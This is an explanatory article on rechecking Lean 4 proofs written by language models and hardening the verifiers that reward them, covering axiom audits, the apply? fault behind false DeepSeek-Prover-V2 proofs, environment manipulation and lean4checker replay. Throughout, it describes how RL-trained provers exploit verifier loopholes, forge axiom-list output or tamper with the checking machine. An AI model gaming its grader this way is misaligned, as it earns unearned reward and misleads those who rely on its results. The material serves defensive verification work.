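# Independent rechecking of machine-generated proofs and hardened verifier pipelines

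## What must hold before a generated proof earns a reward

A proof assistant is a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof against fixed logical rules. Most research on machine-generated proofs now uses the proof assistant Lean 4, which had its first stable release in September 2023. Mathematicians write definitions and theorems in Lean, building on a large shared library called Mathlib, and language models now write proofs in it too. Developers train many of these models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a proof, Lean checks it, and the result becomes the reward.

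The arrangement is appealing because a program with exact rules does the grading. But a file that compiles may still not be a valid proof of the intended theorem. It may contain an unfinished step or an extra assumption, prove a different theorem, or interfere with the checker. Independent rechecking puts a proof that Lean has already accepted through further checks before anyone relies on it or rewards it. Some of these checks rerun Lean's own code, and others use type checkers that don't rely on that code. A hardened pipeline combines several of these checks with a sandbox, a closed-off space for running untrusted code.

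### From source text to verdict

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as a term, an expression in Lean's core language. A term proves a statement if it has the corresponding type, so checking a proof means checking the term's type. For example, the theorem that two natural numbers can be added in either order with the same result looks like this in Lean, with its proof left open.

```lean
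theorem add_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
  sorry
```

Someone who wants the theorem proved writes these two lines, called the reference statement. The model returns a candidate, a file in which a proof replaces the word `sorry`. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* gives the usual proof, by induction on a. For a = 0 the goal is 0 + b = b + 0, which a simplification step proves. For a = n + 1 the proof assumes that n + b = b + n and must show that n + 1 + b = b + (n + 1). Two rewrites move the extra 1 outside each sum, and a third applies the assumption. Each of these steps is a tactic, a small program that builds part of the proof term.

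The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*, a chapter of Lean's official manual, describes how Lean processes such a file one command at a time. The parser turns each command into a syntax tree, and the elaborator, a much larger component, turns the tree into a term. For `add_swap`, the elaborator works out that `+` means addition on natural numbers, runs the tactics and assembles their output into one fully explicit term. In that term, the recursor for natural numbers replaces the word "induction". The recursor is a primitive that covers every number, given a case for 0 and a step from n to n + 1.

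That term goes to the kernel. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a book for people who write their own checkers, defines the kernel as the minimum machinery needed to construct and check elements of Lean's logical language. The kernel computes the term's type and compares it with the statement. It does not search for proofs or fill in missing arguments, and it has no separate termination checker, because the elaborator has already turned recursive functions into more primitive constructions. If the type matches the statement, Lean adds the theorem to the environment, its in-memory table of all declarations accepted so far, with their types and bodies. The next command starts from the updated table.

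After the last command, Lean writes the module's additions to the environment into an .olean file. The file has the same byte layout as the data in memory, so a later run can map it into memory without parsing it. This makes imports fast, but it also means that Lean loads the file without inspecting its contents.

The simplest verifier for a language model runs this whole process and passes the candidate if Lean reports no error.

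### Sorry, axioms and code that runs during compilation

The placeholder `sorry` lets a person postpone a step and continue with the rest of a proof. Lean implements it with an axiom, which is a constant that someone postulates with a type of their choosing and no definition. If the type is a proposition, the constant counts as a proof of it. Lean's *Axioms* lists three that belong to ordinary mathematics in Lean: equivalent propositions are equal (`propext`), one can choose an element from any nonempty type (`Classical.choice`), and related elements become equal in the quotient (`Quot.sound`). The axiom behind `sorry`, named `sorryAx`, supplies an element of any type, and therefore a proof of any proposition. Other axioms record that a proof depends on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, because compiled code did one of the calculations.

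The kernel accepts all of this. A term that uses `sorryAx` has the correct type, given that axiom, and Lean cannot decide whether a new axiom is consistent with the rest. However, Lean tracks dependencies, so a user can list every axiom a theorem depends on, including those that enter through lemmas in other files.

Lean also supports metaprogramming, which lets users write new notation, tactics and commands in Lean itself and use them later in the same file. Mathlib depends heavily on this. But a tactic has to run before the elaborator can produce a term, and elaborating a command can execute arbitrary I/O, including reading and writing files. Compiling a candidate proof therefore means running the submitter's code with the verifier's permissions.

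A filter can refuse files that contain certain words, but it cannot work out in advance what an arbitrary file will do once Lean starts to extend its own grammar. On Zulip, the Lean community's chat forum, Commelin, metakuntyyy and Miller (2025) discussed how much of Lean one could remove and still process Lean files. The answer was not much, and Commelin cited a folklore theorem that "to parse Lean you have to be Lean".

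### Rollouts and the pass/fail reward

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model being trained, seen as a rule for choosing the next token. A rollout is one complete attempt, in which the model receives a reference statement and writes tokens, often reasoning first, until it has produced a candidate. The verifier returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the token sequences of rewarded rollouts more probable.

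The training algorithm receives only the reward, not the reasons for it. Suppose the model attempts one theorem 64 times and only one attempt passes. A common method credits each attempt with its reward minus the group's average, which is 1/64 here. The passing attempt gets 63/64 and each of the others gets −1/64. If the passing attempt succeeded only because of a flaw in the verifier, the update makes the model more likely to use that flaw again. This is most likely on theorems the model cannot yet prove, because there are no valid proofs to share the credit. A false rejection, in which the verifier refuses a valid proof or returns no verdict, makes the model less likely to use a sound method.

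Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) state without qualification in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that provers trained this way will find and exploit any loophole that increases reward. Their main example is a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that let a search tactic report success even though no theorem had passed the ordinary kernel check, and without the usual warning about `sorry`. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, relied on this bug. That is weak evidence for a claim about every loophole. The way reward is calculated is a better reason to take the prediction seriously.

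### Five claims behind a reward of 1

Grechuk (2025) had just learned that relying on a Lean proof takes more than checking that the formal statement is the right one and that the proof compiles. In a post on Zulip, he said he had understood those two checks to be enough. Five things should hold before a proof earns a reward of 1.

1. The proof is complete and uses only allowed axioms.
2. Every declaration in the proof went through the kernel.
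3. The kernel was right to accept them.
4. The theorem is the intended one.
5. The verdict is genuine, and the candidate did not harm the machine that checked it.

Each of the five conditions can fail while the other four hold, as `add_swap` shows. The theorem is true, so a wrong verdict need not put a falsehood into anyone's library, but it does reward the model for a proof it did not give.

Suppose the candidate moves the inductive step into a helper lemma, proves the lemma with `sorry`, and then correctly derives `add_swap` from it. The kernel has checked every declaration correctly and the statement is correct, so only the first claim fails. In the editor, Lean still shows its double check mark beside `add_swap`. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that the mark disregards incomplete proofs in a theorem's dependencies. The claim fails in the same way if the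 candidate declares the inductive step as an axiom.

The second claim fails when `add_swap` is in the environment but the kernel never checked it. Lean's ordinary ways of adding declarations to the environment all go through the kernel, but metaprograms can bypass it by calling lower-level functions, which is known as environment manipulation. Listing the theorem's axioms may then show nothing suspicious, because the list comes from the unchecked declaration. The tactic bug in the DeepSeek proofs broke the same guarantee without environment manipulation. Discussing the case on Zulip, Rute (2025) pointed out that if Lean drops a theorem, a kernel report of "no errors found" does not show that the proof is missing.

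A kernel can also check a term and wrongly accept it. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar found a soundness bug, an error that makes a checker accept a proof of something false. According to the release notes for the fix, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the kernel's handling of one class of type definitions was incomplete, and a malicious metaprogram could use the gap to get any theorem accepted. Such a metaprogram could get `add_swap` or its negation accepted with a worthless proof, and no check that relies on the same kernel would detect the error.

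For the fourth claim, a verifier that checks only for the name `add_swap` and for errors will pass a valid proof that a + 0 = 0 + a filed under that name. Comparing the text of the statement is better but insufficient, because the candidate can leave the line unchanged and redefine `+` earlier in the file, so that the same text elaborates to a different theorem.

The reference statement may itself be wrong, in which case even an exact match is of little use. For example, subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and a person who writes "natural number" where the problem requires "integer" may have stated something quite different from what they intended. The kernel cannot detect such errors because it has no access to the intended meaning. Ammanamanchi and her co-authors audited five widely used benchmarks and found several such errors.

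The last claim can fail even when the proof is correct. A candidate might prove `add_swap` by valid induction and also contain code that alters files on the machine. The verdict on this candidate is right, but the next verdict may be worthless because the altered files could belong to the verifier. Such code could also produce output that the training system mistakes for Lean's report of success. The Lean Language Reference states that once an attacker has compromised the system, no later check on it means anything.

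### Honest error, drift and attack

How a failure comes about matters for the choice of checks too.

An honest error occurs when the writer wants a valid proof but something goes wrong. For example, a tactic may have a bug, an imported lemma may be unfinished, or Lean's parallel processing may mishandle a declaration. Nobody designed these errors to get past a checker, so even a fairly simple second check has a good chance of catching them.

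A trained policy can drift into whatever the verifier rewards without intending to. If one rollout in a million finds a loophole, ten million rollouts will find it about ten times, and each time raises the odds of the next. Unlike honest error, drift repeats itself. Rute suggested that the DeepSeek case might be drift, since nobody in the discussion had seen the model's reasoning, where the faulty step may have looked legitimate. By October 2025 Rute was more worried about long proofs from systems trained with reinforcement learning than about other proofs, because they might contain subtle hacks.

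An adversary, such as a person after prize money or a model that reasons about how its work is graded, looks for the verifier's weakest point. An adversary can also combine faults that would almost never occur together by chance. Kumar demonstrated this in 2026 with a proof that exploited both the kernel bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust.

Lean's developers recognise only two categories of proof attempt. "Honest" covers any attempt to produce a valid proof, bugs included. "Malicious" covers code that goes out of its way to mislead the user or exploit the system, and the developers explicitly include unreviewed AI-generated proofs here. That label is too harsh as a description of a drifting policy, but it is a sensible basis for designing a verifier. The verifier has only the file to check, and a loophole found by ten million samples looks the same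 there as one found by planning.

Not every service follows the rule. According to its documentation, Axiom Math's *verify proof*, an online proof-checking tool, assumes that the Lean environment behaves correctly so that it can operate at scale, and a creative adversary could get an invalid proof past it. For untrusted code, the documentation recommends slower tools that run proofs in isolation.

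### The Lean manual's four levels of validation

The manual arranges its checks in four levels. Each level adds protection beyond the one below it and requires less trust in whoever wrote the proof.

The first level is the double check mark in the editor, or a build that finishes without errors or warnings. It catches an unfinished proof of the current theorem and unintentional bugs in tactics, but it assumes that whoever wrote the imported files was honest and careful. The second level is the axiom audit, which lists the axioms behind the theorem and rejects any outside an allowed set, normally the three standard ones. This exposes homemade axioms and any `sorry` in a lemma the theorem depends on, even indirectly. Both levels are meant to catch honest mistakes. An audit will also stop a policy that has drifted into the crudest shortcuts, but it still assumes that the environment has not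 been tampered with.

The third level is replay, in which a tool reads the stored declarations from the .olean files and sends them through the kernel again, starting from a trusted or an empty environment. The manual calls the tool lean4checker, but it has come with Lean as leanchecker since version 4.28.0, according to the old package's *Deprecated* notice on Reservoir, Lean's package index. Replay catches bugs in Lean's own bookkeeping and metaprograms that bypassed the kernel. The manual recommends it for routine use, partly "as a deterrent against simple attacks", and assumes authors who are not "very cunningly malicious". Of the four levels, replay fits drift best, at least in drift's early stages, though the manual does not say so. It does not protect against deliberately malformed .olean files, and it uses the same kernel as the original check.

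The fourth level, which is meant to guard against an adversary, combines Comparator with at least one external checker. Comparator builds the candidate in a sandbox and checks the exported proof outside it. The manual reserves this level for high-risk settings such as proof marketplaces, high-reward competitions and "unaligned AI". An earlier edition of The Lean Language Reference listed only the first two examples, and at that time Comparator used only Lean's official kernel.

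There is some tension in this advice. If every unreviewed AI-generated proof counts as malicious, every rollout in a training run needs the top level of verification, yet the manual describes that level as necessary only in rare cases. Ammanamanchi and her colleagues recommend the strictest available verification for reward signals, but this adds time to every rollout.

The levels do not match the five claims one to one because the top level adds three protections at once: statement comparison, a sandbox and a second check of the kernel's result. Tools such as Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, which checks a submitted file against a specification, also offer statement comparison separately. The table lists each protection separately, along with what one still has to trust.

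| Claim | Check that supports it | What one still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The proof is complete and uses only allowed axioms | Axiom audit | The environment from which the audit reads |
| Every declaration went through the kernel | Replay from a trusted or empty environment | The kernel, and the format of the stored files |
| The kernel was right | One or more independent checkers | That no proof gets past all the checkers at once |
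| The theorem is the intended one | Statement comparison with the reference | The person who wrote the reference statement |
| The verdict is genuine and the machine unharmed | Sandboxed build, with the verdict reached outside the sandbox | The sandbox, and the code that connects the checks |

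## Finding unfinished proofs and unapproved axioms

The quickest way to look for an unfinished proof is to search its source text for the word `sorry`. This search rejects a valid proof if the word appears in a comment, such as "sorry about the long case split". It also accepts an unfinished proof if the gap is in a lemma from another file, or if a tactic left the gap and nobody typed the word.

Lean's messages are better evidence than a text search, because Lean warns that a declaration uses `sorry` even when the word is absent from the source. But this is a warning, not an error, so a script that checks only whether the file compiled will accept the unfinished proof. The warning also appears only at the declaration with the gap, not at theorems that rely on it.

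An axiom audit uses neither the text nor the messages. It reads the theorem's axioms from the environment after Lean has processed the file.

### Following a theorem's dependencies

In this file, the inductive step of `add_swap` is a separate lemma that nobody has proved.

```lean
theorem step (n b : Nat) (h : n + b = b + n) :
    n + 1 + b = b + (n + 1) := by
  sorry

theorem add_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
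  induction a with
  | zero => exact Nat.zero_add b
  | succ n ih => exact step n b ih

#print axioms add_swap
```

Lean warns about `step` but not about `add_swap`. The command on the last line lists axioms, and here it outputs only `sorryAx`, the axiom behind `sorry`.

To produce the list, Lean looks up `add_swap` in the environment and collects the names of all constants in its statement and proof term, including addition, the recursor for natural numbers and `step`. It repeats this for the type and body of each constant it finds, skipping any it has already visited, and adds every axiom it reaches to the list. Here the search goes from `add_swap` to `step` and from `step` to `sorryAx`. It would also find `sorryAx` if `step` were in an imported file, ten lemmas further down.

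The same walk also deals with a loophole in how people write benchmarks. Most benchmark files state each problem as a theorem and leave its proof as `sorry`. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that Lean then adds the theorem to the environment, where a later proof can cite it as if it were proved. They recommend `proof_wanted`, a command that records a statement without adding it to the environment. This is tidier, but an audit would catch the citation anyway, because the unproved theorem depends on `sorryAx`.

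### The allowed set and native_decide

An audit normally allows the three standard axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. Much of Mathlib depends on them, so a stricter audit would reject a lot of ordinary mathematics.

A list of allowed axioms is safer than a list of forbidden ones because a candidate can declare a new axiom under any name. Unsound axioms can also come from the benchmark. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five benchmarks and got 199 findings of unsound axioms, all in ProverBench, a set of 325 problems that DeepSeek released with its prover. If a problem file already contains an axiom that asserts the desired result, a model can cite that axiom instead of proving the result. An audit rejects such a proof whether the axiom came from the model or the benchmark.

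The hardest case for the allowed set is `native_decide`, a tactic for statements that a calculation can settle, such as that a particular large number is prime. The safer tactic `decide` makes the kernel do the calculation, which needs no extra axiom but can be very slow. With `native_decide`, Lean compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it and records the answer through the axiom `Lean.ofReduceBool`, and the kernel doesn't repeat the calculation.

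Accepting this axiom means trusting both Lean's compiler and the `implemented_by` attribute, which lets a programmer give a function a faster compiled version. The kernel uses the original definition while the machine runs the replacement, and Lean does not check that the two agree. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, both compiler bugs and such replacements have led to proofs of `False`, the proposition that has no valid proof. They want evaluations to ban `native_decide` or restrict it carefully.

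Banning the axiom causes some false rejections, since many theorems proved with it are true. A mathematician who wrote the code and knows what it does can reasonably allow the axiom. Allowing it is much harder to defend in a training run, where the code that Lean compiles and runs may come from the candidate.

### The apply? fault

The tactic bug behind the false DeepSeek proofs shows why relying on Lean's messages is risky. The tactic, `apply?`, searches the library for lemmas that might help with the current goal. A person types it, reads the suggestions and replaces it with one of them. If the search cannot finish the goal, `apply?` fills the gap with `sorry`, so it should not appear in a finished proof.

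Lean distinguishes a `sorry` that someone wrote from a synthetic one, which the elaborator inserts after an error so that it can continue with the file. Lean hides later error messages that contain a synthetic `sorry`, because they usually repeat the original problem. This is sensible as long as every synthetic `sorry` comes with its own error message, but Zhu (2025), in the Zulip discussion *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, found that `apply?` inserted one without reporting an error.

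The DeepSeek proofs also contained a second mistake involving universe levels, the numbered levels into which Lean sorts its types to avoid paradoxes. The proofs used a level that the theorem's statement had not introduced, so Lean stopped processing the theorem. Lean hid the error message because it contained the synthetic `sorry`. Because Lean had stopped before adding the theorem to the environment, it also never reached the step that warns about `sorry`. The user therefore saw no error or warning, even though the theorem had not been added.

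On Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, Zhu found that the editor showed no problem and that even a build set to fail on any warning succeeded. The replay tool lean4checker also reported no problem, probably because there was no theorem for it to replay. Kim Morrison, who reduced the example to a few lines, called the fault a user-interface bug rather than a soundness bug, since no later proof could use the missing theorem. That is right, but the bug still matters for a benchmark, which can count the missing theorem as solved because it never uses the theorem in a later proof.

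Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, describe a training process that could easily have spread the fault. Early on, they had the model attempt problems it had not yet solved and added every proof that Lean accepted to its training data. They then trained a 671-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. In each round, it wrote 32 candidate proofs for each of 256 theorems and received a pass/fail reward for each proof. A smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, learned from the larger model's rollouts and then went through the same reinforcement learning.

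A false proof that passed could earn a reward and serve as an example to imitate. Ren and colleagues report using Lean 4.9.0 for their evaluations. If they also used it in training, the smaller model had several chances to learn to produce such proofs. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, adds that the team seems to have checked its proofs only through the Lean REPL, a program that passes text to a running Lean process and returns Lean's messages. Because the messages were missing, this check could not detect the fault.

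Lean's developers repaired it in two steps. Version 4.13.0 moved the check on universe levels to a later point and improved recovery from errors, so that Lean adds the theorem to the environment and issues the usual warning. That release came months before DeepSeek published its results, and the repair seems to have been a side effect of other work. Zhu then found that a variant using a definition instead of a theorem still produced no message in the then-current release. Morrison announced a fix two days later, for version 4.20.0.

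Grader developers can protect against this problem without waiting for a repair. Morrison argued that any automatic grader should confirm that the theorem it is marking is in the environment. Rob Lewis had written a grader for student homework that does this, and he and Morrison tried it on the reduced example. On Lean 4.9.0 it reported that the declaration was missing, and on 4.15.0 it reported that the proof contained `sorry`. An axiom audit gives the same protection if it treats a missing theorem as a failure. A script that only searches the audit's output for `sorryAx` might miss the problem, because a missing theorem produces no list of axioms.

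Comparator compares a sandboxed candidate with its reference statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that it does not address the `apply?` bug, which in their words "operated below the tactic layer". This is wrong about Comparator's verdict. On Lean 4.9.0 there would be no theorem for Comparator to match with the reference, and they agree with Zhu in their appendix that Lean stopped before it added the theorem. From 4.13.0 on there would be a theorem, but it would depend on `sorryAx`, so Comparator's axiom audit would reject it. The claim is correct only in that Comparator does not restore Lean's missing error message. These predicted results come from how Comparator works, not from running it on the DeepSeek proofs, but Lewis's much simpler grader rejected the reduced example on both versions.

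### PutnamBench scores before and after an audit

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured how much difference an audit can make. They tested three provers (DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B) on four benchmarks: MiniF2F, which consists mostly of competition problems for school students; PutnamBench, with 659 problems from a university competition; and two collections of physics problems. They compiled the proofs on Lean 4.15.0 with the Kimina Lean Server, which keeps many Lean processes running in parallel and reports whether a proof compiles and whether it contains `sorry`.

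They compared two ways of using the same model. In whole-proof sampling, the model writes a fixed number of complete proofs. In tree search, it proposes intermediate steps in plain English and writes complete proofs based on them. The search decides which steps to explore further based on the share of these proofs that passes the server's check and a score from a critic model. Both methods were limited to the same number of complete proofs per problem.

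After the runs, Vamshi and Yang added the `#print axioms` command to every proof that had compiled, then recompiled each one. The results changed a great deal for the DeepSeek model on PutnamBench.

| Method | Proofs per problem | Solved before audit | Solved after audit | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-proof sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| Whole-proof sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 | 44% |
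| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 43% |

The audit changes the comparisons as well as the totals. Quadrupling the number of samples gave whole-proof sampling five more solutions before the audit, but only one more after it. At the smaller budget, the audit reduced tree search's lead from 14 problems to 7. Comparing the methods on compiled proofs alone would have overestimated the value of both more samples and tree search.

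Tree search produced more invalid solutions than whole-proof sampling, 11 against 4 at the smaller budget and 19 against 8 at the larger one. Vamshi and Yang rightly avoid attributing this to the search. Tree search also found more valid solutions, the invalid share at the larger budget was almost the same for both methods, and each count comes from a single run. The search may still contribute, because an invalid proof that passes the server raises the score of its branch, and the search then makes more attempts there. Vamshi and Yang suggest that their search could multiply false proofs from a model that already produces them. Testing this would require rerunning the search with the audit built into the score.

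The same audit found no `sorryAx` in any successful proof by the other two provers. This is good evidence for the Goedel model, which solved up to 36 PutnamBench problems, but weaker evidence for the Kimina model, for which the paper gives no PutnamBench score. The DeepSeek model had no invalid successes on the other three benchmarks. Vamshi and Yang removed only proofs that depended on `sorryAx`, so a proof that used `native_decide` or a custom axiom would still have counted as a success.

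They were right to audit every proof. By their account, DeepSeek's technical report had described the false proofs as combining `apply?` with certain lemmas about cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets, and they used this pattern as a first screen. But the example they print has no such lemma, so a filter that looked for the full pattern would have missed it. It is a proof by induction in which a series of automatic tactics fails on the inductive step and `apply?` comes last. The rest of the proof just passes the result along.

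The evidence does not support Vamshi and Yang's conclusion that the fault in Lean 4.9.0 persists in 4.15.0. Their audit printed a list of axioms for the example, so the theorem was in the environment, whereas on 4.9.0 the fault kept it out. In the test on Zulip, Lean 4.15.0 also gave the normal warning about `sorry` for the reduced example. Lean more likely behaved as intended and the grading software missed the warning, since Vamshi and Yang describe the software's check as a scan for the word `sorry`. The audit corrected their scores, but if this explanation is right, a newer version of Lean would not have.

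### Proofs built one tactic at a time

An audit needs a finished theorem in the environment, but some provers work for a long time without one. They apply one tactic at a time, choose the next based on the remaining goals, and may explore several branches at once. Meanwhile, the proof term contains holes, which Lean calls metavariables. A tactic fills a hole with a term that may contain new holes. The proof seems complete once no goals remain.

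In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) found that the Lean REPL could accept invalid proofs. At the time, the REPL did not have the kernel check the terms that tactics put into the holes. Their prover, which worked through the REPL, found 12 invalid "proofs" that the REPL accepted in the validation half of MiniF2F. When Kripner and Straka compiled one of them as an ordinary file, Lean rejected it because it could not work out a missing part of the term. If each of the 12 belonged to a different problem, they would have added almost five percentage points to the score on these 244 problems, whereas one of the paper's improvements to the search added two.

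In April 2025 the REPL's developers changed it so that the kernel checks the whole proof term after every tactic. This stopped the false proofs but made the REPL reject some correct ones. If a proof splits into two branches and the prover works on them separately, the term checked in each branch always has a hole where the other branch's proof should be, so the kernel check fails even if both halves are correct.

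Kripner and Straka instead check only the new terms that each tactic adds. If every piece has the type of the hole it fills, the whole term has the right type. This method accepts branching proofs and is faster. Over 100 equal steps, rechecking the whole term each time means checking 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 pieces, while checking only the new piece means checking 100. For their final results, they export every proof as ordinary Lean code and have Lean check it without the REPL or their own checking code.

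This last step matters for any prover that searches in pieces, such as Aristotle, which solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The Harmonic Team (2025) explain in *Aristotle* that its search treats two proof states as the same if they differ only superficially. This saves a lot of work but is not strictly safe, because a tactic can occasionally behave differently in two states that look alike. The team say they can work around this in practice. They also shorten proofs and tidy the code after the search, so the final text may differ from anything the search has tested.

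Under this standard, a Lean problem counts as solved only if the system produces a complete Lean proof "without gaps or unsound axioms like sorryAx". Verifying this means recompiling the finished proof as one file and then auditing the theorem, because pieces that pass separately may not fit together.

### An audit inside the candidate's own process

Vamshi and Yang added the audit command to the end of the candidate's file. This is convenient, but the candidate's code then runs first, in the same process. In the Zulip discussion of `apply?`, Morrison mentioned that a file can redefine the `theorem` command to do nothing. A file can also redefine the command that lists axioms, or print a line that looks like that command's output. The list the verifier reads may therefore not come from a walk through the environment.

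This probably made no difference to the PutnamBench results. The DeepSeek proofs had ordinary gaps, and nothing suggests that the model was trying to fool the audit, which was not part of its training. But once the audit becomes part of the reward, a forged axiom list gets the same reward as a valid proof. A separate, trusted program can prevent this by loading the compiled module and listing the axioms itself after the candidate's process has ended.

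Even that program has to work with the declarations that the candidate has stored, so environment manipulation can still deceive it.

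## Replaying a proof through Lean's own kernel

*PSA about trusting Lean proofs* (Limperg, 2023), a Zulip thread, showed how easily an axiom audit can miss a manipulated environment. A short metaprogram added a bogus proof of `False` to the environment, and later theorems could use it because Lean treats everything in the environment as already checked by the kernel. When Kevin Buzzard then listed the axioms of a theorem that relied on the bogus proof, Lean reported none.

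Replay sends the stored declarations through the kernel again in a new process that does not run the candidate's code. It starts from an environment E₀ that is either empty or trusted. The proof passes if the kernel can accept all the stored declarations in some order, checking each one against only E₀ and the declarations already accepted. If E₀ is sound, the kernel is correct and the stored data is well formed, then every theorem that passes has a valid proof of the statement stored under its name, though the proof may use extra axioms.

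Replay removes only the influence of whatever happened in the first process. It runs the same C++ kernel again, so it will normally repeat any errors in that code. Independent checking replaces the kernel too, so a programming error in the C++ code need not recur. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented the first complete type checker for Lean 4 other than the official C++ kernel.

### Metaprograms in the same process

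The kernel never received the bogus proof in Limperg's example, so the example did not involve a soundness bug. In the Zulip discussion, Carneiro said he had known about the problem for some time and regarded it as part of Lean 4's design. Lean 4 represents the environment as ordinary Lean data, so a metaprogram can construct one with any contents, whereas Lean 3 used a closed C++ object that users could change only through approved functions. Carneiro said the command-line option `--trust=0` did nothing in Lean 4, although its name suggests a remedy.

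Arthur Adjedj proposed letting users add declarations only through the function that calls the kernel. Others didn't want to lose the control that Lean 4 gives its users. Eric Wieser pointed out that Lean also needs an unchecked route so that it can reload saved environments without checking every declaration again. Otherwise, importing Mathlib would require the kernel to recheck Mathlib.

Sebastian Ullrich, one of Lean's developers, argued more generally that running metaprograms in the same process as the rest of Lean is "inherently problematic for absolute soundness". Closing off one function does not solve this, because code in the same process could still reach the kernel's memory, the environment and the messages that report the result. Joachim Breitner added that a program with unrestricted I/O could in theory replace the kernel itself.

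People soon found ways around checks built into the file being checked. Wieser wrote a command that compared a theorem's proof with its statement. Kyle Miller improved it but found that circular declarations could still get past it. When Kim Morrison later suggested an interactive replay command, Carneiro replied that the command would work as long as nobody had overridden it.

Ullrich's alternative was a small program that loads the compiled files and sends all their declarations to the kernel "without ever running any metaprograms". Carneiro favoured the same separation and described proof assistants as "proof compilers". On this view, Lean turns source code into low-level proofs, as a compiler turns it into machine instructions, and a small separate program checks the proofs.

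How much this matters depends on who writes the proofs. Carneiro thought it practically impossible to manipulate the environment by accident, because doing so requires low-level functions that ordinary proofs never use. That is reassuring for a mathematician working alone, but Buzzard already expected language models to discover the trick and use it to win Olympiad gold medals.

### How lean4checker works

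Morrison had a prototype the day after Limperg's post and released it as lean4checker two days later. It was about 200 lines long, not counting the kernel, and did not use the elaborator. Most of the work now happens in a library function called `replay`, which Lean's documentation describes.

Suppose a candidate proves `add_swap` using a lemma called `step`, and this time both proofs are complete. In its default mode, lean4checker processes the compiled candidate as follows.

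1. It loads the modules that the candidate imports and uses their declarations as the starting environment.
2. It collects the new declarations from the candidate's .olean file, here `step` and `add_swap`.
3. It picks a declaration and first processes any other new declarations that it refers to. Since `add_swap` refers to `step`, `step` comes first.
4. It rebuilds each declaration from its stored type and body and sends it to the kernel. The kernel either adds it to the environment or rejects it, and a rejection ends the run with an error.
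5. It compares certain constants that the kernel generates by itself with the versions stored in the file.

If the candidate had inserted `add_swap` with a meaningless proof term, the fourth step would fail because the term's type would not match the statement. Morrison's prototype rejected Limperg's bogus proof of `False` in this way. It also rejected a circular example, in which a declaration served as its own proof. The kernel reported an unknown constant because the constant that the declaration relied on was not yet in the environment.

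The fifth step is there because some constants never go to the kernel as separate declarations. A user defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its elements, which Lean calls constructors. The natural numbers have two, one for 0 and one that turns n into n + 1. The kernel uses this definition to generate the recursor, which is the induction principle for the type. If a forged recursor for the natural numbers required only the case for 0, then 0 + b = b + 0 would be enough to prove `add_swap`, and any false statement about natural numbers that holds at 0 would have a proof too.

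The first release of lean4checker skipped these constants, and within hours Henrik Böving asked whether someone could exploit this. Morrison confirmed the gap. If a file contained a forged constructor that nothing else in the file used, the tool dropped the constructor and passed the file. When the tool then checked a second file that imported the first, it accepted the imported environment, including the forged constructor, without rechecking it. Morrison had a fix less than two hours after Böving's question. The new version sent each inductive type's definition to the kernel and required the stored constructors and recursors to be identical to the ones the kernel generated.

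Carneiro thought the deeper cause was that nobody had designed environments for replay. An .olean file contains the results of adding declarations, not the original requests, so a replay tool has to reconstruct the requests. Each detail it fails to reconstruct or compare is a possible gap. Lean 3 avoided this by exporting the list of changes to the environment.

The `replay` function can also move declarations safely from one environment to another. In the Zulip discussion *Lean.Replay* (2024), Morrison recalled that the Lean REPL uses the function. Limperg added that Aesop, a tactic that searches for proofs automatically, uses it to combine environments from different branches of its search. He thought replay was safer than copying the declarations, though copying would be simpler.

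### Trusted imports and the --fresh option

By default, the tool accepts everything the candidate imports. With `--fresh`, it starts from an empty environment and replays the imported declarations as well. In current versions of Lean, the commands for the two modes on a module called `Candidate` are:

```
lake env leanchecker Candidate
lake env leanchecker --fresh Candidate
```

The default mode establishes that the kernel checked every declaration in a single-file candidate, provided that the file's imports come from a trusted build that the candidate could not alter. A training system can arrange this by checking Mathlib once and giving each candidate a read-only copy. If a candidate could write to the library's files during compilation, it might put an unchecked theorem in one of them, and the default mode would accept that theorem as part of the starting environment. A fresh replay would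 send the theorem to the kernel, which would reject it. The default mode is also insufficient if a model submits several modules and the verifier checks only the last one.

The Lean Language Reference recommends `--fresh` for checking an important theorem and treats trusted imports as a way to save time. Trusting imports can save a lot of time, because a fresh replay of even a short proof rechecks all of Mathlib if the proof imports it. The replay also runs on a single thread, and Morrison's announcement of the option warned users to expect a wait. Chris Bailey, who wrote the independent checker nanoda, argued in Rute's (2025) Zulip discussion *A better Lean checker* that full replay suits important published results but not AI training loops. His objection applies much less to the default mode when someone has already checked the imported library.

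The tool can also check a whole project without a single long run. If the user names no module, it checks every compiled module in parallel, including Lean's own library and the project's dependencies. Each module relies on its imports, but the tool checks those too, so the chain of checks leads back to modules that import nothing. With the forged constructor, such a chain broke because one check silently dropped a constant that the next check trusted. With that gap closed, checking every module separately should check nearly as much as `--fresh`, as long as the files don't change between checks.

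Lean has included leanchecker since version 4.28.0, released on 17 February 2026, so users no longer have to find a copy of lean4checker that matches their version of Lean. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.28.0* (2026) lists the change under the heading "External Checker", which is misleading. The tool uses Lean's kernel, so its original README states that it is not an external verifier.

The library function changed in July 2026. Lean's documentation shows that the current version works directly on the kernel's form of the environment. The old function remains only as a deprecated wrapper around the new one.

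### What a successful replay leaves open

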